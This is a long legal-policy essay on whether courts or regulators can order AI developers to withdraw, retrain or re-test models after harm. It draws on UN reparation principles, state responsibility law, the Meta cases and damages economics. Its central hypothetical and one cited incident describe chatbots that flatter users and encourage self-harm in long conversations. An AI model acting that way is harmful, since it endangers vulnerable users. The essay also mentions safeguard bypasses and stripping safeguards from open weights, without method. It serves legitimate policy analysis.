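# Guarantees of Non-Repetition for AI Harm: Orders to Withdraw, Retrain or Re-test a Model

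## What can be ordered after an AI system causes harm

A guarantee of non-repetition is a measure that a wrongdoer must take to prevent the same wrong from happening again. The term comes from international law, where the wrongdoer is usually a state and the measure might be reforming the army or repealing a bad law. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an order concerning the system that caused the harm. A court or regulator could order a company to withdraw the system, retrain it, or test it before putting it back into use.

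In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old man talks to a chatbot most evenings for two months. When he tells it that he is thinking of hurting himself, it first gives him a helpline number. Weeks later, hours into a conversation, it drops that advice and begins to encourage him to hurt himself. He injures himself badly but survives. He sues the company that built the model and runs the app, and a court finds the company liable. On the day of the judgment, the same model, unchanged, is answering several million other people. It also runs inside a second company's study-help app.

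The court can make the developer pay the person harmed, but payment alone doesn't change the model. Does the developer also have to change the model? If so, would the change prevent the harm from happening again, and could anyone force the company to make it?

Research on AI incidents already separates compensation from changes to the system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) sorts the results of disputes over AI into outcomes for the people affected, such as compensation, and outcomes for the AI system, such as repair or withdrawal. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined a large set of recorded incidents and found that AI companies provided compensation in 53 cases and led the removal of content or the recall of a product in 97. It classes compensation as the only response that gives the injured person direct material help. A recall protects people who would have used the product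 later, so it is unclear whether the man in the chatbot case can claim that he is owed one.

### Five forms of reparation

Reparation is everything a wrongdoer owes a victim. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), adopted in December 2005, divides it into five forms. The document concerns gross violations of human rights, mostly by states, so it is debatable how well it fits a civil suit against a software company, but its list is still a good guide to what a victim might ask for.

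- Restitution puts the victim back, as far as possible, where he was before the wrong. If the man lost his job while he was in hospital, he gets it back.
- Compensation is money for damage that can be valued economically: his medical bills and lost wages, and also his suffering.
- Rehabilitation is care, such as the psychological treatment he needs afterwards, along with legal and social services.
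- Satisfaction covers acknowledgement and truth. The developer apologises and publishes an account of how its safeguards failed. The UN text also files cessation, the ending of a wrong that is still going on, under this heading.
- Guarantees of non-repetition are measures against a recurrence. The developer withdraws the model, or changes it so that it no longer encourages self-harm.

### The parts of a deployed system

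In news reports and court filings, "the model" usually means a whole product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter use, in which a model consists of the numbers that training produced plus the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models together with an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the pieces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. An order could target the model, the interface or the configuration.

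The innermost part is the weights, a set of numbers that anyone who holds them can copy like any other file. Developers first produce the weights through weeks or months of training on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then fine-tune the model in shorter rounds of training, showing it good answers or rewarding it for giving them. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights directly, but sometimes it leaves them frozen and adds a small set of trained numbers called an adapter, which Sun and colleagues also count as part of the model.

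A developer can change some parts of an AI system without training the main model. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how it handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. It trains the model to respond well, which changes the model's weights. It also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that Claude receives before every conversation in the company's own app. A safety classifier, a separate and smaller model, scans conversations for signs of risk. When it finds them, the app shows a banner with helplines.

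These outer parts can fail on their own. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The company responded by adjusting the thresholds at which the classifier intervenes, which does not change the main model's weights. The parts also affect one another. Some of Anthropic's classifiers can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. OpenAI announced a router that would send conversations showing acute distress to a different model from the one the user had picked. With such a router, the chatbot in the invented case might switch between two models, and an order that named only one would not cover the other.

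People can reach the model through the developer's app or through the model's programming interface (API). The man had the app on his phone, with its age check and its record of earlier chats. The API lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its answers. The study-help app uses the API but has its own screens and can have its own system prompt, so a new banner in the developer's app would not appear in it.

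These divisions have mattered in real disputes. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) by agreeing to restrict access to its database of faceprints. According to Sun and colleagues, the settlement did not restrict the recognition algorithm, and Clearview could still sell it without the database.

### Hosted models, open weights, and who controls what

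Finally, an order might try to reach copies of the model that other people hold. The number of these copies depends mainly on how the developer released it.

A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can change it for all users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invented case. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

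Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b this way and cannot undo the release. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, at over 3 million a month. People who hold a copy can switch off any external filter and fine-tune away the trained-in safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some indirect substitutes for this lost visibility, such as watching for misuse of similar hosted models and checking the modified versions that people publish, but says they do not fully replace it. A court could still order the developer and the download site to stop offering the file, which would make the model harder to get but would not disable existing copies.

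Control is also split between the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use in a product or service. In the chatbot case, the first company is both, and the study-help company is only a deployer. The EU AI Act defines the roles differently. Under Article 3, a company that markets an AI system under its own name is a "provider", even if it built the system on someone else's model. The study-help company would therefore be a provider, and a school that used its app would be the "deployer".

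The division affects who is held responsible for the harm. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two creators of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the ability to produce sexual content came from the model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked at what the two had added: changes to the system prompt, how they had set the safety constraints, and the app's overall design. An order to retrain the model would not have addressed these additions.

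### Withdraw, retrain, re-test

Each of the three orders is vague until it answers some further questions.

An order to withdraw requires a company to stop making a model or a system available. It has to state whether it covers every user, only minors, or business customers on the API as well. EU law distinguishes "withdrawal", which keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, from "recall", which gets back or disables a system that deployers already have. An order against the chatbot might need to do both, since closing the developer's app would leave the study-help app running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt machines, describes the general problem that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

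The order also has to specify where it applies and for how long. A withdrawal can be permanent, last for a fixed period, or last until the company meets a condition. Only a conditional withdrawal gives reason to expect that the product will be different when it returns. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023 over the use of personal data, including in training. The restriction covered only Italy and ended once OpenAI had added disclosures and new rights for users. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed any personal data from the model.

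A judge who orders a developer to retrain a model needs to specify the change required. Strictly, retraining means training a model again, from the start or from an earlier version. But a judge who writes "retrain" might be content with fine-tuning, a better classifier, or even a new system prompt, and these differ enormously in cost and in what they change. Developers also combine different kinds of changes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that combined new training with "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations when they bear on a serious risk. The company's measure of safe responses improved by 50% in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that ran across several conversations. The published figures do not separate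 the effect of the training from that of the notes.

So a court could name the layer, or it could name the result and leave the method to the developer. A named layer is easier to tick off, but the developer may do exactly what the order says and still have a dangerous chatbot. A named result avoids this, at the price of needing a test. (An order to destroy a model, known as model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, is a different thing again: it requires no replacement.)

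An order to re-test requires a changed model to pass a fresh evaluation before it can stay in use or return to use. The order must specify who runs the test, which could be the developer, an independent laboratory or the authority itself. It must also set a standard, and the choice of standard can decide the outcome. In Anthropic's figures from December 2025, the older model Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved a clear risk of self-harm, and its successor Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. The gap was much wider in scenarios that ran over several turns, where the older model responded appropriately 56% of the time and the newer one 86%. The man in the invented case came to harm late in a long conversation, so a re-test that used only single messages could pass the model that injured him.

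Anthropic also ran these tests without Claude's system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. That is sensible for a developer studying its model, but an order to re-test would have to specify whether the tests should cover the model alone or the product that people use.

### Before liability, after it, and without it

The same words, "withdraw the model", can appear in three kinds of order with quite different foundations.

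Once the court in the chatbot case has found the developer liable, it can consider an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction at this stage may be permanent. The St. Lucie Clerk's *Permanent injunction*, an entry in a Florida court glossary, distinguishes this kind of order from temporary relief. A guarantee of non-repetition fits naturally here because the court has already established the wrong that the company must not repeat.

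A court can make an interim order while the case is still running. The man might ask it to take the chatbot away from users in crisis until trial. Nobody has yet proved that the developer did anything wrong, so courts set demanding conditions for these orders. In the United States, the applicant has to show, among other things, that he is likely to win in the end, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency. Florida's attorney general sought such an emergency order against OpenAI in September 2026, as Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*. The requests included a bar on offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

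A regulator's order may require neither liability nor a victim. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that no one had shown any harm. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending with the worldwide return of Fable 5 on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the bypass.

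Companies also agree to many of these orders. A consent order is a binding order with terms agreed between the company and the authority, and a private settlement can impose similar duties. Clearview accepted the limits on its database without admitting liability. A victim may therefore see a system changed even though the company never concedes that it wronged anyone.

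## Whether an order to change a model counts as reparation

An order to fix the chatbot could be reparation the developer owes the injured man, or a public safety measure that a court happens to impose in his lawsuit. International law offers support for both views. The UN General Assembly's Basic Principles list guarantees of non-repetition as a form of reparation, while the main rules on state responsibility, completed in 2001, treat them as separate from reparation. Both texts were written with governments in mind, so the answer largely depends on how far their reasoning applies to a company.

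### How the Basic Principles would treat each order

Most duties in the Basic Principles fall on states, but under one sentence of paragraph 15, "a person, a legal person, or other entity" liable for reparation should provide it to the victim, or repay the state if the state has already done so. This includes companies, which are legal persons. The sentence doesn't make anyone liable, though, so the man in the chatbot case would first have to win under ordinary domestic law. Paragraph 17 requires the state to enforce domestic judgments for reparation against the "individuals or entities" responsible. If an order to retrain a model counts as reparation, this duty covers it.

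Under paragraph 18, victims should receive "full and effective reparation" in the five forms, as far as each is appropriate and proportional to the gravity of the violation, so a victim is not always entitled to all five. Compensation, in paragraph 20, includes mental harm, lost education and "moral damage", but a court cannot price a dangerous chatbot's continued operation as a loss to the man. If he has any claim to have the chatbot changed, it must rest on another form of reparation.

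The obvious heading is paragraph 23, which lists eight guarantees of non-repetition:

- civilian control of the armed forces
- fair civilian and military proceedings
- a more independent judiciary
- protection for lawyers, doctors, journalists and human rights defenders
- human rights training, especially for police and soldiers
- codes of conduct
- ways to prevent and monitor social conflicts
- reform of laws that contributed to the violations

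Only a government could carry out most of these measures. Companies appear once, in 23(f), which calls for promoting the observance of codes of conduct and ethical norms by public servants and also "by economic enterprises". Even there, the guarantee comes from whoever promotes the code, presumably the state, and the company is supposed to follow it.

The list in paragraph 23 includes nothing like a product recall. But it sets out what guarantees "should include", which allows for other measures, and the text as a whole contains a measure related to each of the three orders.

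How a withdrawal is classified depends on its timing. Taking the chatbot offline while it is still encouraging users to hurt themselves ends a continuing wrong, which counts as satisfaction under paragraph 22(a). If the developer has already fixed the fault, keeping the chatbot offline is purely preventive and falls under paragraph 23.

Retraining is most like the reform of a bad law in 23(h). A bad law keeps producing the same result until someone amends it, and so does a model with a bad tendency. (The item on training police and soldiers looks closer, but that is mostly a pun.)

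An order to re-test a model has the weakest claim to count as reparation because a test changes nothing by itself. It could count as a way of holding a company to a standard, as in 23(f), but it makes more sense as part of an order to retrain the model, with the test showing whether the retraining worked.

### Which AI harms are serious enough

The Basic Principles concern "gross" violations of human rights law and "serious" violations of humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). They don't define "gross", but the preamble describes violations so grave that they are an affront to human dignity, and other paragraphs mention disappeared people and abducted children.

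Some uses of AI could reach that level. An army might choose targets with a system despite knowing that it confused civilians with fighters. A police force might use face recognition to round up members of a minority. A social media platform's ranking system might spread calls to kill people during a war, as claimants in Kenya and the United States have alleged. In each example, a government, an armed group or a mob commits the central violation, and the AI company is at most a contributor.

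The chatbot case almost certainly doesn't involve a gross violation of human rights. The man's injury is severe, but it came from a faulty commercial product. The same is true of most AI harms that people bring to court, such as bad medical advice or a leaked conversation. A welfare agency whose software discriminates may be violating human rights, but not grossly enough to meet that standard.

The Basic Principles have little authority for these lesser harms. Paragraph 26 preserves the right to a remedy for victims of "all violations", but only where they already have that right under other law. Even for gross violations, under the preamble, the Principles create no "new international or domestic legal obligations", and the General Assembly only recommended that states take them into account. A judge in the chatbot case could use the five forms as a checklist of what repair might involve,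 but would need another legal basis for the order.

### Guarantees outside reparation

The rival classification comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law. Its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* set out what a state owes after it breaks an international obligation. Article 30 covers cessation and non-repetition, and Article 31 covers reparation. A separate chapter lists the forms of reparation as restitution, compensation and satisfaction, and does not include guarantees of non-repetition.

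According to the United Nations' *State responsibility*, the Commission had by 1995 provisionally adopted an earlier draft that placed guarantees of non-repetition in an Article 10 *bis*, right after the articles on restitution, compensation and satisfaction.

Under the final Article 30, a state must stop a continuing wrongful act and offer "appropriate assurances and guarantees of non-repetition, if circumstances so require". In its commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, the Commission distinguished these guarantees from reparation. Reparation deals with an injury that has already happened, while a guarantee is meant to restore confidence that the state will respect its obligation from now on, so its focus is "prevention rather than reparation". The Commission conceded that the two overlap in practice, since a state may ask for the repeal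 of a law as satisfaction. It also called guarantees "rather exceptional" and kept the wording flexible because some states had made excessive demands.

One of the commentary's examples is a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which sent sulphur dioxide across the border into the US state of Washington in the first half of the twentieth century. The arbitrators in the dispute between the two countries awarded compensation and also specified measures that the smelter had to adopt to "prevent future significant fumigations in the United States". The case was formally against Canada, but the measures governed how a private company ran its plant, which is quite close to telling a developer how to run a model.

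### LaGrand and the limits of a guarantee

The leading case on guarantees concerns Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers who had lived in the United States since childhood. They were arrested in Arizona in 1982 after a failed bank robbery and later sentenced to death for murder. The authorities did not tell them they had a right to contact the German consulate. Germany learned of the case only in 1992, from the brothers themselves, and by then a US procedural rule prevented the brothers from raising the failure in court. Karl was executed in February 1999. The following week the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay Walter's execution. Arizona executed him the same day, according to the ICJ's press release, *Court Finds That Orders Indicating Provisional Measures Are Legally Binding*.

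Germany continued the case and asked for a general assurance that the United States would not repeat the violation. It also wanted US law and practice to make the right to consular help effective, with a proper review of convictions in death penalty cases.

The United States objected that the court had never ordered such assurances and had no power to do so. It added that no country could promise that its police would never again forget to inform a foreigner. However, it was already running a prevention programme. It had distributed over 60,000 copies of a brochure and over 400,000 pocket cards to police and other officials, was training officials, and had opened a permanent office to deal with the problem. Germany replied that "apologies or the distribution of leaflets" could not remedy violations that ended in executions.

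The ICJ (2001) agreed that an apology was not enough, but held that the US commitment to carry out the programme met Germany's request for a general assurance. The court said the programme couldn't rule out another failure, but that "no State could give such a guarantee". It also held that if the United States again failed to inform a German who went on to receive a severe sentence, it would have to review the conviction and sentence, by means of its own choosing, taking the violation into account.

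An AI developer likewise can't promise that a chatbot will never again encourage self-harm. In Anthropic's tests, even the newer model sometimes failed in conversations of several turns. A guarantee modelled on LaGrand would commit the developer to specific preventive measures, such as new training and a better classifier, and set a consequence if the same failure recurs, such as withdrawing the chatbot from users in crisis.

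The judgment also shows how little a court may require. Germany had listed nationals arrested since January 1998 who said that nobody had told them of their rights. The United States called the list misleading. The court accepted the programme without resolving that dispute or setting a test of whether the pocket cards worked. A judge who trusted a developer's safety programme in the same way might never find out whether the chatbot had changed.

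### What the classification changes

A judge who can grant an injunction may not need to decide whether it counts as reparation. Domestic law has its own tests, which a later section covers. The classification still affects several practical questions, though the international rules apply to companies only by analogy.

Whether an order to change a model counts as reparation affects who can ask for it. Reparation is owed to the victim, but an uninjured state can sometimes demand guarantees of non-repetition, according to the United Nations commentary, because other states also have an interest in the rule. If the order is mainly preventive, it is natural for an attorney general or a regulator to seek it, even if no injured person has sued.

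Under the Basic Principles, reparation should be proportional to the violation and the harm suffered. A court applying that standard might hesitate to take a chatbot away from several million people because of one man's injury, however bad. The commentary exempts cessation from the proportionality limits that apply to restitution, so the developer would want to argue that the wrong is over, and the man that it continues every time the chatbot talks to someone in his situation.

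Timing matters for the same reason. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbour. France later agreed to keep two of the agents on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but let them leave early. New Zealand asked for them to be sent back. By the time the arbitrators ruled in 1990, the three years had run out, and they held that France no longer had an obligation to resume. AI companies often replace a model within months, so by the end of a trial the model that injured the man may already have been retired. An order to withdraw it would then have no effect, and only a guarantee covering its successor would help.

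The classification also affects settlement. A victim can normally accept money and give up the rest of his claim. According to the commentary, an injured state can't always do this, because it may lack the authority to release the wrongdoer from an obligation still in force. By the same logic, the man could settle the claim for his own injury but couldn't excuse the developer from a duty it owes to its other users.

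Some tribunals may be able to award reparation but not guarantees. In *Belokon v. Kyrgyz Republic*, an investor asked an arbitral tribunal for assurances about the state's future conduct. The tribunal refused because nobody had sufficiently established its authority to grant them. Arbitrators hearing a claim against an AI company could face the same difficulty.

### Extending the idea to companies

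The strongest support for applying guarantees of non-repetition to AI developers comes from the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. They cover companies directly and apply to business-related human rights abuses, not only gross ones. However, they are not a treaty and don't bind companies.

Under Principle 25, states should ensure that people harmed by such abuses have an effective remedy. The commentary lists apologies, restitution, compensation and fines, along with "the prevention of harm through, for example, injunctions or guarantees of non-repetition". Prevention can therefore be part of a remedy, which is a broader term than reparation, but the commentary doesn't say whether prevention is also reparation. A later United Nations report on access to remedy noted that the Guiding Principles also never explain what makes a remedy effective.

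Under Principle 20, companies should track whether their response to a human rights problem is working, using suitable indicators and feedback from the people affected. This is close to a re-test. For the chatbot, it could mean measuring how it responds late in long conversations about self-harm and asking former users what it told them when they were in crisis. However, the company would be checking itself, and the Guiding Principles set no pass mark.

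What a company should do also depends on its part in the harm. If it caused the harm, it must act immediately to stop or prevent it (Wisniak 2025, *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*). If it contributed, it should end its contribution and use its influence to reduce any remaining harm. If it is connected to the harm only through its products or business relationships, what it should do depends more on its influence and on how severe the harm is, and Principle 22 does not require it to provide a remedy itself.

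The chatbot's developer clearly belongs with the companies that caused harm. The study-help company would be harder to place if a student using its app suffered the same kind of injury. The company chose the model and offered it to students, but can't retrain it. It could change its own system prompt, press the developer for a fix, or switch to another model. Wisniak raises this problem for online platforms that moderate content with other companies' language models. A platform that built its own model could correct the model or its training data, but when it relies on another company's model, it is unclear who has to fix the errors. Wisniak calls for closer analysis of how the Guiding Principles apply to each company.

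*Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), from the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) B-Tech project on technology companies, urges companies to put as much investment and ingenuity into remedies as into innovation, and warns that they may lose public acceptance if they don't. A victim can quote this in a negotiation, but it isn't legally enforceable.

### The claims against Meta

The two largest attempts to hold a company responsible for harm done by its algorithms involve Facebook, which Meta owns. Both allege that Facebook's recommendation systems, which decide what posts people see, helped cause mass violence.

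Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. In 2021, during the war in Tigray, a widely shared Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of ties to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from the university and shot him dead. His son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty International researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law organisation.

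According to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024), the claimants argue that Facebook's recommendation systems promoted hateful and dangerous posts during the war. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that they want a "restitution fund" of $2.4 billion for victims. They also asked the court to make Meta stop recommending posts that incite violence, which is in effect a request for a guarantee of non-repetition, though it is not called one.

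The case has moved slowly. In April 2025, the High Court rejected Meta's argument that local courts had no power over a company not registered in Kenya (The Star, *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence*, 2025). The court found the questions new and complex enough to need a bench of several judges (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others*, 2025). It sent the case to the Chief Justice to appoint them, and Meta asked for permission to appeal (Amnesty International, *Kenya*, 2025). The case was due back in the High Court on November 12, 2026, nearly four years after it began. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. If so, that would be awkward for the petitioners, who would need the state to enforce any order they won.

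The case over Myanmar has gone worse for the claimants. In 2021 a Rohingya refugee filed a class action in the United States, alleging that Meta's algorithms had spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A second woman joined her later, as MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* explains. They argued that Meta had designed Facebook in a way that encouraged this content.

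On April 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). It relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. Judge Marsha Berzon, on the three-judge panel, thought earlier decisions had stretched this protection too far. Without those decisions, Berzon would not have applied it to recommending content or connecting users, according to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, and urged the full court to reconsider. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing, which Meta opposed in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

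Section 230 blocked the claim itself, so the American judges did not need to consider a remedy, and calling a new ranking system "reparation" would not have helped. If the Kenyan petitioners win, the court will have to decide whether Meta owes them a different ranking system as well as money.

### What the victim gets out of it

The main objection to calling such an order reparation is that it benefits future users, not the person who was harmed. Even if the retrained chatbot never encourages self-harm again, the man still has his injuries. The company might also present the improved chatbot as his remedy and offer him less money. This is plausible, because *What Comes After Harm?* found more cases in which AI companies led a content removal or product recall than cases in which they paid compensation.

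One reply is that the victim may be a future user himself. The man talked to the chatbot most evenings and might return to it in another bad week. After crowds repeatedly demonstrated against the US embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, President Johnson told the Soviet government that "Expressions of regret and compensation are no substitute for adequate protection". The embassy still had to operate there. But the man's own safety would justify only a narrow order, such as one requiring the developer to close his account or send his conversations to a safer model, without changing the chatbot for anyone else.

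No such narrow fix exists for the victims of the Facebook posts. Closing Abrham Meareg's account would not protect his family, because the danger comes from what Facebook shows other people. Tekle could become a target through the same system without ever logging in. The Basic Principles recognise that violations can target groups as well as individuals. When a system has helped spread hatred of the Rohingya or of Tigrayans, the people it might harm next belong to the community it has already harmed. Changing the ranking system therefore protects the victims, and the objection is much weaker in these cases.

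Prevention may also be what a victim wants most. Some injured people say they sued so that nobody else would go through the same thing, and money alone doesn't achieve that. But a victim's wishes can't determine what he is owed, since the man might also want the developer to build a hospital. Changing the chatbot has a better claim to count as reparation than building a hospital because it removes the fault that injured him.

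The remaining reply is that an order to change a model acknowledges the wrong done to the victim. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that Abrham Meareg has described his case as a fight to make Meta accept responsibility for algorithms that promote hatred. A company that pays him but leaves the algorithm alone can treat his father's death as a business expense. An order to change the algorithm makes that harder because the order identifies what was wrong with the algorithm. But it acknowledges the wrong only if the court has found the company liable. Clearview accepted restrictions on its database without admitting liability, and a deal like that gives victims little acknowledgement. A public apology or a court's declaration would also acknowledge the wrong, and would cost far less than retraining a model.

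These replies justify treating the order as reparation for people who remain in danger from the same system, especially when it has harmed a whole group. They are weaker for the man in the chatbot case. He has some personal stake in a safer chatbot, but the best reason to order one is to protect the several million other people who use it. The court should therefore assess his compensation as if the developer had changed nothing, since changing the model doesn't reimburse him for his treatment or lost wages.

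## When damages prevent the next harm and when they do not

Compensation is for an injury that has already happened, but the prospect of paying it can change what a developer does next. If the chatbot's developer had to pay every user its model injured, it would have a financial reason to repair the model even without a court order. Whether damages can replace a guarantee of non-repetition in this way depends on how much the developer expects to pay and how much the repair costs.

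### The repair condition

A developer that cares only about money repairs its model if

**C < p × N × H**

Here C is the cost of the repair, N is the number of people the unrepaired model would injure, H is the loss to each of them, and p is the share of victims who recover that loss. The right-hand side is the developer's expected liability. C includes both the engineers' time and any lost revenue, since a chatbot that breaks off certain conversations may lose users.

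Suppose the chatbot injures 100 people a year, each of whom loses $2 million. A repair costs $50 million, and the developer will replace the model after a year anyway. The total harm is $200 million, so the repair is worth four times its cost. But only one victim in ten recovers anything. The others never connect their injury with the chatbot, can't afford a lawyer, or lose in court. The developer's expected liability is therefore $20 million, and it saves $30 million by leaving the model alone. It would repair the model only if more than one victim in four recovered.

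Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If the model stayed in use for three years, the expected liability would reach $60 million and the $50 million repair would pay for itself. But few repairs work completely. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about self-harm, the newer model failed about two-thirds less often than the older one. If injuries fell by the same proportion, the repair would save only about $13 million a year in damages. Low settlements also weaken the incentive, since a victim who settles for half his loss adds only half that loss to the company's liability.

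### Multiplying the award

The textbook answer to a low p is to multiply damages by 1/p. In the example, each of the ten successful claimants would receive $20 million instead of $2 million. The developer would again expect to pay $200 million, the full amount of the harm, so it would make the repair.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply this reasoning to awards that exceed the victim's loss, arguing that courts should ordinarily grant them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. This conflicts with existing law, which puts weight on how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how rich the defendant is. The repair condition doesn't depend on the company's wealth, since spending $50 million to avoid paying $200 million makes sense for a large company and a small one. Still, managers may not give much attention to a bill that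 is tiny beside their company's profits. According to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million judgments in New Mexico against Meta, which made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025.

The multiplier has practical problems even when the company can pay. Someone has to estimate p, which means estimating how many injuries went unreported. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019), a law review article on how courts should respond to harm by AI systems, points out that this is especially hard for new technologies. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed about nine times the compensation. The example just fits, because $18 million in punitive damages is nine times the $2 million in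 compensation. If only one victim in fifty recovered, the punitive damages would have to be 49 times the compensation.

In other situations no multiplier helps:

- **The company can't pay.** A start-up with $30 million in the bank can neither make the repair nor pay $200 million. Its owners lose the same amount whether the judgment is for $40 million or $400 million. Lemley and Casey expect this to become more common as AI systems get easier to build, and suggest that courts will then look past the owner or user to the manufacturer.
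- **The loss is catastrophic.** Suppose a company worth $300 million runs a system with a one-in-ten chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million. But the company can lose at most $300 million, so its expected liability is only $30 million, and it will skip a $50 million repair that it could easily afford. This is true even if every victim would win in court.
- **Nobody can prove causation.** If a parole algorithm treats one group slightly worse, the pattern may be visible in thousands of decisions while no single prisoner can show that it kept him in jail. Then p is zero, and there is no award to multiply.
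- **The harm has no agreed price.** Lemley and Casey cite estimates of the value of a human life that range from $70,000 to $16.3 million around the world. US agencies have mostly used figures of about $6 million to $9 million, while courts typically award a fraction of that for a wrongful death. If H is too low by a factor of five, so is the incentive.

Even damages set at the correct amount may not influence the people who could prevent the next harm. Polinsky and Shavell warn that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers, not the employees at fault. Lemley and Casey add that the engineers who train a model may have no reason to think about legal costs, and may resent the legal department for raising them.

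### A price or a prohibition

Under the repair condition, a developer can also be better off leaving a dangerous model alone. If the repair cost $300 million, a developer that paid all 100 victims their full $2 million each would still save money by changing nothing, and the chatbot would injure another 100 people the next year. An economist might accept this because the repair costs more than the harm, but the victims might object that they never agreed to give up their health for $2 million.

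*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplied the standard way of describing this disagreement. Once the law has given someone a right, it still has to determine how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the right by paying an amount set by a court or another public body. If a right is inalienable, its holder can't sell it.

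In the chatbot case, damages protect the man by a liability rule and an injunction by a property rule. If his right were inalienable, the developer could not take away his claim through its terms of use.

Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law normally uses liability rules for accidents. A driver doesn't know whom he might hit. If he needed prior consent, he would have to negotiate with everybody on his route over the price of an arm or a leg, and nobody could drive. A thief, by contrast, knows what he will take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. Charging him only the market price would let anyone turn a property rule into a liability rule at will, so the law adds a penalty to the value of the goods.

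Before the first injury, an AI developer is like the driver, since it can't tell which of several million users its chatbot will harm. The comparison fits less well after a court has identified the fault, because the developer then knows what the model does and to what kind of person, even if it can't name the next victim. If it keeps the model running because damages are cheaper than the repair, it has begun to treat damages as a price it can pay to injure people without their consent.

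The closest comparison is Calabresi and Melamed's polluting factory, whose owner also knows about the harm and often knows who suffers it. They suggest that courts tend to award damages for pollution when they aren't sure who can avoid the harm most cheaply. When they are sure, they can forbid the pollution without valuing everyone's losses. The developer can obviously prevent the chatbot's behaviour more cheaply than a user in crisis can, which favours an order. But a court may be less sure that a particular repair is worth making, because a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide might turn away people whom such conversations help.

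A mistaken prohibition is also hard to undo by bargaining. If a court stops a factory that is worth more to its owner than clean air is to 10,000 neighbours, the owner would have to buy out all of them to restart it, and some would hold out for more. A developer could not buy consent from several million users.

Calabresi and Melamed described another option, in which the neighbours can stop the pollution but must compensate the factory. Courts would struggle to collect the money from everyone who benefits, but a government could. This approach might suit the withdrawal of a useful model whose developer has done nothing wrong.

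### Remedies built for people

Many legal remedies rely on human psychology. People fear prison, feel shame, and hate giving up money they have already made. Lemley and Casey argue that none of this works on a machine, which responds to a penalty only if someone has built the penalty into how it makes decisions.

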